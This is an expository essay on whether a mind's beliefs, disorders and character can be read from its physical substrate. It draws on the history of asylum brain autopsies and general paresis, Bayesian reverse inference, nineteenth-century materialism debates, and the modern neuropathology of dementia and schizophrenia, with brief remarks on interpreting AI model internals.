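# Can a mind's beliefs and character be read from its physical substrate? Evidence from brain autopsies, epilepsy, delusions and the internals of AI models

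## What would it take to read a belief from a physical object?

The substrate of a mind is the physical system that carries it. A person's substrate is the brain. If a language model has anything like a mind, its substrate is computer hardware and a set of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. For two centuries doctors have looked for the causes of madness in the brain. They cut open the brains of asylum patients, people with epilepsy and killers, and their successors added scanners, implanted electrodes and maps of the wiring between nerve cells. Engineers now do something similar with AI models, whose internal numbers they can copy and inspect at will. This work raises the question of how much an inspector could learn from a substrate about whether a mind was disordered, what sort of person it belonged to and what it believed.

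Almost everyone accepts, in some form, that the mind depends on its physical substrate. The claim that an observer can read the mind from that substrate is much stronger, though people often conflate the two. How well the stronger claim holds up varies a great deal with what the observer hopes to read.

### Belief, delusion and character

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Philosophers describe a belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The proposition is the content of the belief, or what the belief is about.

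An inspector would therefore have to find both the proposition and the attitude taken toward it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that someone who knew only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" were active in an AI system could not tell whether it was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition would not be enough either, since a system can hold the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Likewise, a man can believe that a double has replaced his wife, dread it, or be making up a story about it.

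Beliefs also last longer than thoughts. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional or standing belief, and they call a thought occurrent while it is passing through a person's mind. The Stanford entry gives the example of Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely crosses his mind.

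Philosophers disagree about where the belief is during the rest of the year. On the most common view, Harry stores a representation with that content and retrieves it when he sees a tie. Others hold that believing something is simply being disposed to act, speak and feel in the appropriate ways, whatever internal mechanism is responsible. Even philosophers who favour storage have to accept that some beliefs are not stored separately. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that the brain keeps a separate record of each.

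A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly against strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not explain. The glossary of the DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, also requires the belief to be false. This requirement is probably a mistake, because a man can have the delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) notes. Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all, because patients do not always act on them. In *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) mention a man who said the nurses wanted to poison him but ate the food they brought. They reply that ordinary people also fail to act on what they believe, which seems fair.

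These definitions rest on how a person behaves and reasons, and don't mention any mechanism in the brain. Someone who could extract "my neighbour is a terrorist" from a brain would therefore still need to know what evidence the person had met, and what the people around him believed, before calling it a delusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on delusions, reports critics' objection that the reference to culture rules out group delusions by definition. But even if that reference were dropped, one would still need to know what evidence the person had.

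Character is a person's or system's lasting dispositions to feel, choose and act in certain ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* explains dispositions with the example of a sugar cube, which is soluble even when dry. Similarly, a generous woman is still generous while she is doing her accounts. Dispositions of this kind allow exceptions, so one lie does not make someone a liar, and people normally judge character by watching someone over years and in many situations. Someone reading character from a physical object would have to judge it without observing behavior. Chemists can predict that sugar will dissolve without testing it because they know enough about its molecules, but nobody has a comparable theory of honesty.

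### Four levels of what inspection might show

Edwin, a hypothetical retired clockmaker, spends his last three years insisting that a double has replaced his wife, Clara. Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion. When Edwin dies, a pathologist who knows nothing about him receives his brain. She might hope to establish four things, from coarse to fine.

1. That something is abnormal. She finds a lesion, a visible area of damaged tissue, on the right side of the brain.
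2. Which disorder it is. The scar has the look of an old stroke and not of a tumour or a dementia. The great historical success at this level is general paresis, a fatal form of insanity with paralysis that doctors eventually traced to syphilis.
3. The general theme or trait. She works out that Edwin's trouble had to do with the identity of people close to him, and not with persecution or grandeur. Or she works out that he had been a suspicious man all his life.
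4. The particular belief or motive. She learns that Edwin thought a double had replaced Clara, and not his sister, and that this was why he changed the locks one night in March.

It is easy to mistake success at one level for success at the next. A pathologist who correctly identifies a stroke has not shown that Edwin had delusions, since most people who have strokes do not develop any. Each level is also harder than the last because there are more alternatives to distinguish. A brain is either abnormal or not, and a textbook can list the disorders, but nobody can list every possible belief. The Stanford entry on belief notes that people can believe an indefinitely large number of things, including that elephants despise bowling.

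### Structure and activity

Structure is what remains when a system stops running: tissue, wiring and the strengths of the connections between nerve cells in a brain, or the weights in an AI model. Activity is what happens while the system runs, such as the firing of nerve cells or a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes an input. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's standing attitudes lie in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. If brains are roughly similar, an autopsy can reveal standing beliefs at best, because it examines only structure. Edwin's nerve cells have stopped firing, so there is no activity left to show what he was thinking when he died.

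There is good evidence that long-term memories are stored in the brain's physical structure. In some operations on the heart and great vessels, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain can become inactive for a time, yet patients still have their old memories afterwards. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites this evidence and reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% of whom agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells and in the strength of those connections.

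Far fewer thought that anyone could read a memory there. Respondents considered an ideal case in which scientists had a static snapshot of an entire brain, down to the individual biomolecules, and knew enough to interpret it. Of those who answered, 45.6% agreed that the scientists could in theory recover at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

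Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and one author works at a foundation devoted to preserving bodies and brains, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. Still, the gap between 70.5% and 45.6% suggests that many people who are confident about where memories are do not think a perfect picture of the place would be enough. Edwin's pathologist has only a knife, some stains and a microscope, which give her a far from perfect picture.

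### Why dependence does not make a brain readable

Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy would sell for less, but it must show the same arrangement of shapes and colours, because nobody could change the arrangement without changing the pigment. Likewise, if the mental supervenes on the physical, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Edwin would share his mental life. Even dualists, who think that mind and matter are different kinds of thing, can accept a version of this thesis, provided that laws of nature tie the two together.

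However, any number of physical differences can exist without a mental one. Two people can both believe that Paris is the capital of France even though their brains differ in countless details. So an inspector who finds a difference between two brains cannot assume that it makes any difference to the minds.

Supervenience also leaves open whether anyone can work out the mental facts from the physical ones. A written text depends wholly on its ink, in the sense that nobody can change a word without changing a mark. Yet someone who doesn't know the script could measure every stroke and understand nothing. For well over a thousand years, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, though anyone could copy them. Scholars eventually deciphered them using information from outside the inscriptions they wanted to read. They had the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in both Egyptian and Greek, and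 they knew Coptic, a late descendant of the Egyptian language.

Edwin's pathologist needs a key of the same sort. She would need records of what earlier patients believed while they were alive, and she would have to know of some feature shared by the brains of those who held the same belief. That feature would also have to indicate the same belief in a new brain. If each brain develops its own way of representing beliefs as it learns, she could not use a key made from other people's brains to read Edwin's.

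The comparison with ink makes the inspector's task look easier than it is in one respect. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, so their meaning depends on who is writing as well as on the ink. Externalists hold that the content of a belief likewise depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. Daniel Dennett argued that a belief need not be a separate inscription in the head.

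Donald Davidson, who brought supervenience into the study of the mind, wrote in *Mental Events* (1970) that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones, but that this does not make them reducible to physical ones by law or definition. He offered an analogy from logic. In a consistent formal language rich enough to express some arithmetic and describe its own grammar, each sentence is a string of symbols, and one can single out any true sentence by its spelling. But Alfred Tarski proved that no rule stated in terms of spelling alone, however complicated, picks out all the true sentences and no others. Davidson warned against pressing the analogy, since he had no such proof about minds. It does show that one set of properties can depend completely on another without any general rule for translating between them.

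Chalmers quotes David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, which concerns an imaginary man named Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl but nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or language. Lewis's instruction is "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Supervenience implies at most that the problem has only one solution, and it provides no method for finding it.

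### Reverse inference

In practice, inspectors usually reason backwards from a correlation rather than apply a translation rule. Studies find that people with some disorder tend to have a certain feature in their brains, so a pathologist who sees the feature infers the disorder. In brain imaging this is called reverse inference, and the psychologist Russell Poldrack set out its limits in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). The inference is logically invalid, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. The feature can still be good evidence of the disorder, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

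Suppose that a finding F is present in 80% of people with a disorder D and in 10% of people without it, and that 1% of the population has the disorder. The rule gives the probability that a person with the finding has the disorder:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / ( P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D) )

= 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 0.075

The answer is about 7.5%, which surprises most people. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disorder, and 80 of those 100 show the finding. Of the 9,900 people without the disorder, 990 also show the finding. So 1,070 people show the finding, but only 80 of them have the disorder.

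The result depends on selectivity and the prior. Selectivity is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disorder than in people without it, here eight. The prior is the probability of the disorder before anyone checks for the finding. On a hospital ward where half the patients have the disorder, the same finding would raise the probability to 89%. A feature that works well as a diagnostic sign in a clinic can therefore be nearly useless for identifying people with the disorder in the general population.

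Poldrack applied the calculation to one of the most famous pairings of place and function in neuroscience, that of language with Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Someone who started at even odds that a person was using language would therefore raise the probability to 69% after seeing activity there, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Activity in a smaller region was stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide.

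The habit of inferring a mental state from activity in one brain region has persisted. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* about an article headed "You Love Your iPhone. Literally", which had based that claim on activity in the insular cortex. They objected that a region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that studies of decision making link the insular cortex more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

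Identifying a belief is harder at the finer levels because the prior probability is lower. Suppose Edwin's pathologist wanted to pick out his belief from a thousand equally likely ones, using a finding as selective as the one in the example. Her probability of being right would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. More findings could help. Three equally selective, independent findings would multiply the odds by 512 and raise her probability of being right to about one in three. But findings from the same brain are seldom independent. A stroke that kills nerve cells in one place also makes the fibres leading away from them degenerate, so a pathologist who treats the two as separate evidence counts the same stroke twice.

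## What did asylum doctors find in the brains of the insane?

In the early nineteenth century, European asylum doctors began opening the skulls of patients who died in their care, eventually by the thousand. Physicians in Paris were already tracing lung and heart diseases to visible damage in those organs after death. If madness was a disease of the brain, the same method should reveal its cause. The physician Pierre Cabanis had argued in an 1802 book that thinking is the brain's special function. *Lire la folie à crânes ouverts* (Walusinski, 2020), a history of these autopsies, describes how his book encouraged asylum doctors to look there.

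Early autopsies did not all link madness to the brain. Pierre-Antoine Prost opened hundreds of bodies in and around Paris and concluded that madness was essentially a disorder of the lining of the gut. In London, Haslam complained in *Observations on Insanity* (1798) of "very erroneous notions" about the state of the brain in mania, especially about how firm or soft it was.

### Why Pinel and Esquirol were doubtful

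Philippe Pinel, the most influential asylum doctor of the age, published his treatise on insanity in 1801. He had read the autopsy reports of Johann Greding, a German physician, and praised the effort, but he asked whether anyone could connect how a brain looked after death with the failures of intellect seen in life. He also asked how anyone could tell disease from natural variation. Most doctors began counting diseased brains before they had answered this second question, although their counts depended on it.

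Greding described the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity at the back of the brain, as "ready to burst" in 80 of 100 maniacs. Half a century later, the London anatomist Coote pointed out in *Remarks Upon the Morbid Anatomy of the Brain in Insanity* (1851) that the membranes closing off the back of this cavity are loose and would lift away as fluid collected, so there was nothing to burst. Greding had also found the choroid plexus, a tangle of blood vessels inside the ventricles, healthy in only 16 of 216 cases. Coote could not recall a diseased one from autopsies at Bethlem, a public asylum in London, unless he counted small cysts that were just as common in patients who had died of other illnesses elsewhere.

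Pinel's pupil Étienne Esquirol thought that the passions were the most common cause of insanity. He reported that doctors had found brain lesions only in patients whose madness was complicated by paralysis, convulsions or epilepsy, and that many other brains showed nothing abnormal, even when the patient had been mad for years. In 1838 he was still complaining that research on brain anatomy had produced a better description of the organ but no useful knowledge about thought. He nevertheless wrote that madness depends on some unknown change in the brain, though he believed that the trouble often began elsewhere in the body. *Objections by Pinel and Esquirol to the cerebral localization of madness*, a recent historical study, claims that both men categorically rejected a cause in the brain, which seems too strong for Esquirol.

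Étienne-Jean Georget, who trained under both men at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, had no such reservations and declared in 1820 that madness was a disease of the brain. Yet he had opened more than 300 bodies and did not think he had seen the disease in them. He reported that the changes he found had developed after the madness and were part of whatever illness had killed the patient. Only patients who were paralysed or had long been demented had badly damaged brains. Georget's autopsies therefore gave him almost no direct evidence of a physical cause, and he believed in one on other grounds.

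### Bayle and the paralysed patients

Antoine Laurent Bayle was 23 when he defended his thesis in November 1822. It described patients at Charenton, an asylum outside Paris where he had worked, who were both mad and partly paralysed. At first their speech became thick and their walk unsteady, and many were excited and fixed on a single delusion. Several believed they had great rank or wealth. The paralysis and the mental disorder worsened together until the patients were demented and helpless. When Bayle opened their skulls, he found the arachnoid, one of the thin membranes around the brain, thickened and opaque, and the membrane beneath it engorged with blood. He called the condition chronic arachnitis, meaning inflammation of the arachnoid.

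Vincenzo Chiarugi in Italy and Haslam in London had described grandiose madness with paralysis in the 1790s, but they assumed, as Esquirol and Georget later did, that the patients had two illnesses at once. Bayle treated the delusions and the paralysis as stages of a single disease with a single cause. He could connect them because he had followed the patients through the whole course of their illness instead of seeing only their brains.

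The thesis named two other possible causes of insanity, gout and chronic inflammation of the gut. By 1825 Bayle argued more broadly, under the title of a "new doctrine" of mental illness, that most insanity was a symptom of chronic inflammation of the brain's membranes. He followed this in 1826 with a book containing detailed autopsies of 80 cases.

Critics soon attacked the wider claim. Georget rejected it because he had found nothing of the kind in most of the 300 patients he autopsied. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud objected in 1825 that inflammation of the arachnoid could not cause delirium unless the brain beneath it was also inflamed, because the arachnoid is not the organ of thought. Antoine-Marie Chambeyron, another pupil of Esquirol, accepted in his 1826 thesis that arachnitis was one cause of insanity among many. He added that doctors were still far from being able to trace any type of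 insanity to a particular part of the brain, as Walusinski (2017) notes in *Antoine-Marie Chambeyron (1797–1851)*.

Although the critics were right about the wider claim, Bayle was right about the disease, which doctors came to call general paralysis of the insane, or general paresis. They disagreed for decades about what it looked like in the brain. Jean-Baptiste Delaye emphasised hardening of the whole organ. Louis-Florentin Calmeil, who like Bayle had trained at Charenton, studied about fifty cases and decided that the main damage was inflammation of the grey matter at the surface. Maximien Parchappe examined 131 patients who had died at an asylum near Rouen and concluded that softening of the outer layer of the brain was the constant sign of the paralytic form, and that the changes in the membranes were secondary. All these men were describing recognisably the same patients. They identified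 the disease by the stumbling speech, unsteady walk and fatal decline, then argued about what they had found in the skull.

### Counting lesions

The most candid of the large surveys came from the Vienna asylum, where 179 patients died in 1853 and doctors autopsied 171 of them. In *Retrospect of the Autopsies Performed in the Vienna Lunatic Asylum* (1855), Gaustek compared the findings with the patients' diagnoses and concluded that a given form of mental disease could not be traced to a particular change in the organs with scientific exactness, or even with probability.

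Just over half of the 171 brains had swollen, waterlogged membranes, about half had excess fluid in the ventricles, and a fifth were harder than normal. Only 19 (11%) looked entirely normal. But almost every common finding appeared in almost every kind of patient. Brains with no visible disease also appeared in all the main groups, most often in the "depression-forms", chiefly melancholy.

A single finding, such as hardening, was weak evidence for a diagnosis. Hardening was most common in the melancholic group, at 30%, and least common among patients with mania and other states of excitement, at 15%. But Gaustek's percentages imply that only 23 of the 171 patients belonged to the melancholic group, and that they had 7 of the 37 hardened brains. Finding a hardened brain therefore raised the probability of melancholy only from 13% to 19%, and a pathologist who diagnosed melancholy on that basis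 would be wrong about four times out of five.

The Vienna results were discouraging, with one exception. Gaustek found membranes stuck to the surface of the brain mainly in dementia with progressive paralysis, the disease Bayle had described thirty years earlier. Bayle and Parchappe had found the same pattern.

Gaustek also collected the totals of earlier doctors, and took comfort from the shrinking number of brains in which nobody could find anything wrong.

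| Series | Brains examined | Abnormal to the eye | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinel | 261 | 68 | 26% |
| Esquirol | 277 | 77 | 28% |
| Vienna, 1853 | 171 | 152 | 89% |
| Parchappe | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Webster (Bethlem) | 72 | 72 | 100% |

He saw the figures as a sign of progress. Doctors may have become more thorough, but that alone is unlikely to have raised the proportion from a quarter to 100%. The microscope cannot explain Vienna's share, because Gaustek's colleagues did not use one. A looser definition of abnormal would also raise the figures. Gaustek admitted that he had counted every degree of extra firmness as "sclerosis", and that only two of his 37 cases were very marked.

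Coote was scathing about how loosely writers on insanity used "hardening" and "softening". He thought they should first consider the patient's age, the manner of death, the time of year, the weather, and where and how long the body had lain. A brain starts to soften soon after death, and softens faster in summer than in winter. By Coote's standards, hardening and softening caused by disease were both extremely rare at Bethlem.

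### What the tables lacked

None of these series had a proper comparison group. To know whether fluid in the ventricles was related to insanity, the doctors needed to know how often it occurred in sane people of the same age who had died in similar ways. Coote described one such person, a beadle in a public institution who drank heavily and had gout and heart disease. For years the man complained of dizziness and a weight in his head, and a loud knock at the door could make him fall down senseless, but he did his job with his mind unaffected until he had a fatal stroke. His ventricles held about three ounces of fluid, roughly ten times what Coote took to be normal and as much as most of the Bethlem patients had. The stroke may have added some of the fluid, but the case still supports Coote's remark that the same appearances occur in people who "retain their faculties to the last".

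The doctors also knew whose brains they were looking at. A surgeon who opens the skull of a man he has watched raving for ten years will look hard for something wrong, and with no agreed standard of firmness or fluid he will probably find it. Nobody in these series asked a pathologist to sort unlabelled brains into sane and insane. *Problems for Pathologists* (1876), an article signed only "L. L. D.", reports the opinion of a doctor named Dickson that nobody would be justified in declaring any brain to be that of a madman. If he was right, inspection did not reliably reach even the first of the four levels.

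Asylum autopsies were also a biased sample, because they showed the end of an illness and seldom its beginning. *Post-Mortem Examinations in Asylums* (1900), a letter to a medical journal, quotes Dr Wallis, a former government inspector of asylums, who said most of the work went into the "utterly wasted and degenerated brains" of late general paralysis, old age and chronic epilepsy. He wanted the brains of patients who had died of something else, such as pneumonia, early in an attack of mania or melancholia. Without them, nobody could tell a cause of insanity from one of its effects, or from the effects of years in an asylum. Coote had seen women who died soon after the onset of madness following childbirth, and some had no changes in their brain membranes. He inferred that the thickened membranes of chronic patients resulted from disturbed circulation that went with insanity, and did not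 cause the insanity.

The tables included little of what the patients had thought or said. Gaustek sorted patients by broad form of insanity, such as mania, melancholy or dementia. He conceded that a comparison with individual symptoms would be more valuable, but far more laborious. Two years later, Hood published more autopsies from Bethlem in *Pathology of Insanity* (1857). He added short sketches of the patients because a bare extract from the autopsy book came "without any clue to the psychological character of the case".

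Many doctors thought the omission sensible. George Man Burrows, in a treatise that *Book Reviews* (1828) quotes, asked what use there was in studying the character of a delusion. He could not see why it mattered whether a patient thought he was a god or a king, when the doctor could be looking for signs of damage. Another reviewer of the treatise, in *Commentaries on the Causes Forms, Symptoms, and Treatment of Insanity*, agreed, adding that it did not matter whether the patient thought he was a teapot or a tiger. This may have been reasonable advice about treatment, since doctors had no remedies for particular delusions. But doctors who did not record what their patients believed could not discover whether patients with different beliefs had different brains. The asylum series therefore provide almost no test of the fourth level, the particular belief, and only a crude test of the third.

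### How general paresis became a disease of known cause

Georget mentioned syphilis as a cause of madness as early as 1820. Walusinski credits him with foresight, which is generous, because Georget thought the madness came from distress. He had in mind seduced girls who were deeply upset to find themselves infected.

Doctors were slow to connect general paresis to syphilis, and much of the evidence came from living patients. From the 1850s they noticed how many people with general paresis had had syphilis years before. In 1897 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing reported an experiment, unethical by modern standards, in which a doctor inoculated paretic patients with material from syphilitic sores. The patients had no known history of syphilis, but none of them developed the usual first sore, which suggested that they were already infected. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes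 syphilis, now called *Treponema pallidum*, in 1905, and a blood test followed a year later. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore reported finding the bacterium in the brains of people who had died of general paresis.

They found the syphilis bacterium in only a minority of the 70 brains they examined, whereas Gaustek had found excess fluid in half of his. But the bacterium was a far more selective finding, because it does not turn up in the brains of people who have never had syphilis, while fluid in the ventricles turned up in patients of every kind, and in Coote's beadle. A pathologist who found the bacterium together with the characteristic inflammation and loss of nerve cells could confidently diagnose the disease without knowing anything about the patient.

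The success encouraged psychiatrists to expect lesions in other kinds of insanity, and Alois Alzheimer was already searching for one in what is now called schizophrenia.

The third level was partly within reach. Grandiose delusions were so typical of general paresis that a pathologist who recognised the disease could guess, with better than chance accuracy, that the patient had believed himself rich or powerful. But her guess would rely on what other doctors had recorded at the bedside, and some patients were melancholic instead. *Problems for Pathologists* cites the French psychiatrist Jules Baillarger, who found exactly the same structural changes in paretics who died manic, melancholic or neither. She also could not have worked out from the bacterium or the damage it did whether the man had thought himself Napoleon or the owner of a thousand ships.

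### What opponents of materialism made of the lesionless brains

People outside the asylums cared about these autopsies because they seemed to offer evidence about the soul. Materialists held that the mind is nothing more than the workings of the body. Finding disease in every mad person's brain would seem to support this view, while a mad person with a healthy brain would seem to be a counterexample.

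The best-known English quarrel began with William Lawrence, a surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital and at Bethlem. In lectures to medical students, he taught that brain matter can feel and think, and that life results from "organization", meaning the structure of living bodies, with no separate principle added. He used insanity as evidence. He argued that its symptoms are related to the brain as indigestion is to the stomach, and said he had found obvious disease in almost every insane person's head he had opened.

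The clergyman Thomas Rennell replied to Lawrence in *Remarks on Scepticism* (1819), chiefly on the question of life. According to an admiring review, his main point was that Lawrence had assumed what he set out to explain, because he defined organization as the composition that distinguishes living bodies and then explained life as the result of organization. The objection to the definition is fair, but it leaves open whether the brain thinks. The reviewer was more worried about morals, and feared that materialism would leave nothing to restrain criminals "but the axe and the gibbet".

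A young physician then answered Rennell in a pamphlet, which a medical journal reviewed in *A Letter to the Reverend Thomas Rennell, Concerning His Remarks on Scepticism* (1819). The physician said he shared Rennell's religious principles, but he corrected Rennell's physiology and maintained that the principles survived the correction. The reviewer agreed that Rennell had not sufficiently admitted how closely mind and matter depend on each other in this life. Both believed in an immaterial soul and accepted the mind's dependence on the brain without alarm.

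The hospital governors suspended Lawrence for what the Monthly Repository's *Correct Statement of Medical Dispute on the Origin of Vitality* (1819) called his "metaphysical heresy", and he made peace with them by withdrawing the book. He stayed at Bethlem for decades and carried out the 72 examinations that John Webster published, in which every brain showed some alteration. They may have been careful work, but this was the only series in Gaustek's list without a normal brain. Lawrence had risked his career on the claim that insane brains are diseased, so a blind reading would have been worth having.

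Both sides understood that insane patients' brains without lesions could support the spiritualists, who thought the mind immaterial. *On the Medical Treatment of Insanity*, a London lecture of 1852, complained that Esquirol had "somewhat encouraged the doctrine of the spiritualists" by reporting so many. The lecturer claimed to have analysed 10,000 published cases and found changes in the great majority. His authorities included Pinel, Esquirol and Georget, who had disagreed about what counted as a change, and adding up their cases could not settle that disagreement.

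The physicist John Tyndall revived the quarrel in his 1874 presidential address, *Address delivered before the British Association assembled at Belfast*. He staged a debate between a follower of the Roman materialist Lucretius and Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who had defended the survival of the soul. The Lucretian argued from diseased brains. If the self used the brain as a telegraph operator uses his battery, he said, it would still know that it existed when the brain failed, as the operator does when the battery fails. But nothing in a man knocked unconscious seems to correspond to that operator. The Lucretian also argued that if brain disease can turn an exemplary man into "a debauchee or a murderer", it is hard to say in what sense the real man remained as he was.

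Tyndall's bishop asked how anyone could get from the motions of atoms, which have no sensation, to sensation and thought. He did not dispute the facts about brains, but said that one could follow light into the eye, trace the disturbance through the nerves to the brain, and still have no idea why a feeling accompanies it. In the printed version, Tyndall said he found this unanswerable.

Tyndall's critics brought up the brains without lesions. In *Materialism* (1875), Winn, a former asylum physician, accepted that bodily illness can disturb the mind, as in feverish delirium. But he questioned whether anyone had positive evidence of brain disease in every case of acute mania, and he regarded the degeneration seen in chronic patients as an effect of their insanity. In *Materialistic Psychology* (1877), Donald, a Louisiana doctor, wrote that anyone who compares the brain's fine anatomy with the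 impressions made on the mind will not find those impressions in the brain's substance.

"L. L. D." based his case on patients who got better. One woman had been deeply melancholic for 16 years and seemed to be sinking into dementia. Then she began to take notice of things, and eventually she went back to teaching children. Another had been so violent and degraded in her habits that her family kept her in a garret and pushed her food through the door. One evening at the asylum she listened to the music of her own country, and twelve hours later she was perfectly well. General paralytics sometimes improved so much that he had discharged two of them as cured, though the disease later killed them. If a physical lesion made these people mad, he asked, had it healed overnight, or had they become sane with the lesion still in place?

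### Two bad inferences

Winn's question is a good objection to the idea that a fixed, visible lesion produces each symptom of madness. But it doesn't show that the madness had no physical basis, because he considered only the brain's structure. A brain's activity can change within seconds while its tissue looks the same. Winn himself agreed that fever causes delirium through the body, and delirium often clears within a day after the fever does.

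The less likely an examination is to reveal a physical cause, the less a lesionless brain counts against one. Suppose the odds are even that a patient's madness has a physical basis in the brain, and that the examination would detect such a basis one time in ten. A normal-looking brain then lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. If the examination would detect it 95 times in 100, the same result lowers the probability to about 5%. Doctors working with a knife and the naked eye were surely much nearer the first case. Before 1905 nobody who examined a paretic brain knew what organism to look for, and in 1913 two experts who did know missed it in most of the brains they examined. Hawkes, a hospital surgeon with no wish to defend the soul, wrote in *The Materialism of Insanity* (1855) that nothing was yet positively known about the subtle change in nerve tissue as it passes from health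 to disease. That ignorance was a reason to withhold judgement.

The materialists could not have proved their case from autopsies either, even if every insane brain had shown a lesion. Such a finding would have supported the claim that madness depends on the brain, but a dualist could accept that and say, as the young physician of 1819 did, that disease had damaged the instrument the soul works with. *Insanity* (1820), a review of several books on the subject, predicted that materialists would always find arguments in the mind's dependence on matter, and their opponents in the strangeness of mind. The review then turned to practical pathology.

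Doctors also could not infer a patient's ideas from a lesion. The Vienna autopsies are good evidence of this because some of the lesions were so large. One 34-year-old patient had a foreign object driven through the skull into the brain. The patient had had epilepsy since youth and had been struck in a tavern three or four years before death. In the asylum the patient was demented, with fits and occasional excitement, but the doctors found no symptom that clearly pointed to the object. Another patient had a cancer the size of an egg deep in the brain, and the doctors had recorded headaches, excitement and then dementia. Gaustek concluded that neither the individual brain changes nor any combination of them definitely indicated what mental disturbance the patient had had.

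## Can a pathologist recognise schizophrenia or dementia in a dead brain?

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the brain of a woman who had become demented in her early fifties. It contained deposits and tangled fibres that pathologists still use to recognise what is now called Alzheimer's disease. He also examined the brains of people with dementia praecox, the old name for schizophrenia, an illness of delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought that usually begins in early adulthood. Neither he nor anyone since has found anything in the brain that would let a pathologist diagnose it.

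### How pathologists diagnose dementia

Alzheimer's disease leaves two kinds of deposit in the brain. Plaques are clumps of a protein fragment, beta-amyloid, between the nerve cells. Tangles are twisted fibres of another protein, tau, inside the cells. In Lewy body disease, a protein called alpha-synuclein gathers into small round bodies inside nerve cells. *Clinical Trajectory of Late‐Onset Delusional Disorder Toward Evolving Dementia With Lewy Bodies* (Fujishiro, Takeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when stained with ordinary dyes, these bodies have a pink core and a pale halo in the brainstem. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, they lack the halo and are harder to see, so pathologists use antibodies that bind to the protein and make it visible.

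Antibodies have made the diagnosis fairly routine. Gibson, Grinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Co‐pathology in Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease*, studied brains from São Paulo's autopsy service. Pathologists stained samples from 14 regions of each brain. They rated the plaques from none to frequent and scored the spread of the tangles from 0 to VI. A brain counted as having Alzheimer's disease if its plaques were at least moderate and its tangles had reached stage III. Lewy bodies counted if they had reached the cortex or the limbic regions, which deal with emotion and memory, but not if they were only in the brainstem.

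The pathologists made these diagnoses without knowing how each person had been in life, a precaution missing from the asylum series. They could therefore identify the disorder, the second of the four levels, from tissue alone. They found Alzheimer's disease without Lewy body disease in 392 brains, Lewy body disease without Alzheimer's in 112, and both in 70.

Even so, relatives reported that 34% of the people with only Alzheimer's disease and 54% of those with only Lewy body disease had been mentally normal three months before they died. A pathologist can therefore identify the disease correctly but misjudge whether the person had dementia. Gibson and colleagues use separate terms for the two, reserving "Alzheimer's disease neuropathological change" for the changes seen in the tissue.

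### The "graveyard of neuropathologists"

Stevens (1982), in *The neuropathology of schizophrenia*, counted more than 250 papers on the disease's pathology published before 1952, when leading specialists met in Rome and failed to agree on what they had seen. Most of the central Europeans reported fairly specific changes, such as shrunken "dwarf cells" deep in the brains of nine out of ten catatonic patients. Their British and American colleagues generally attributed such changes to convulsive treatments, surgery, the process of dying or decay after death. Cell counts also conflicted. One researcher found no loss of nerve cells in the cortex in 1929, but another reported in 1972 that 70% of them were missing from two layers of selected frontal areas.

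That same year the American neurologist Fred Plum called schizophrenia "the graveyard of neuropathologists". Kleinman, Hyde and Herman argue in *Methodological Issues in the Neuropathology of Mental Illness* that the remark was meant to encourage the use of better techniques, though people usually quote it as a verdict on the whole enterprise. They contrast schizophrenia, where researchers had no comparable visible change to guide them, with Parkinson's disease, in which a small dark region of the brainstem loses its pigment. Parkinson's researchers knew where to look, and when they measured the brain's chemistry they found too little dopamine, which led to a treatment.

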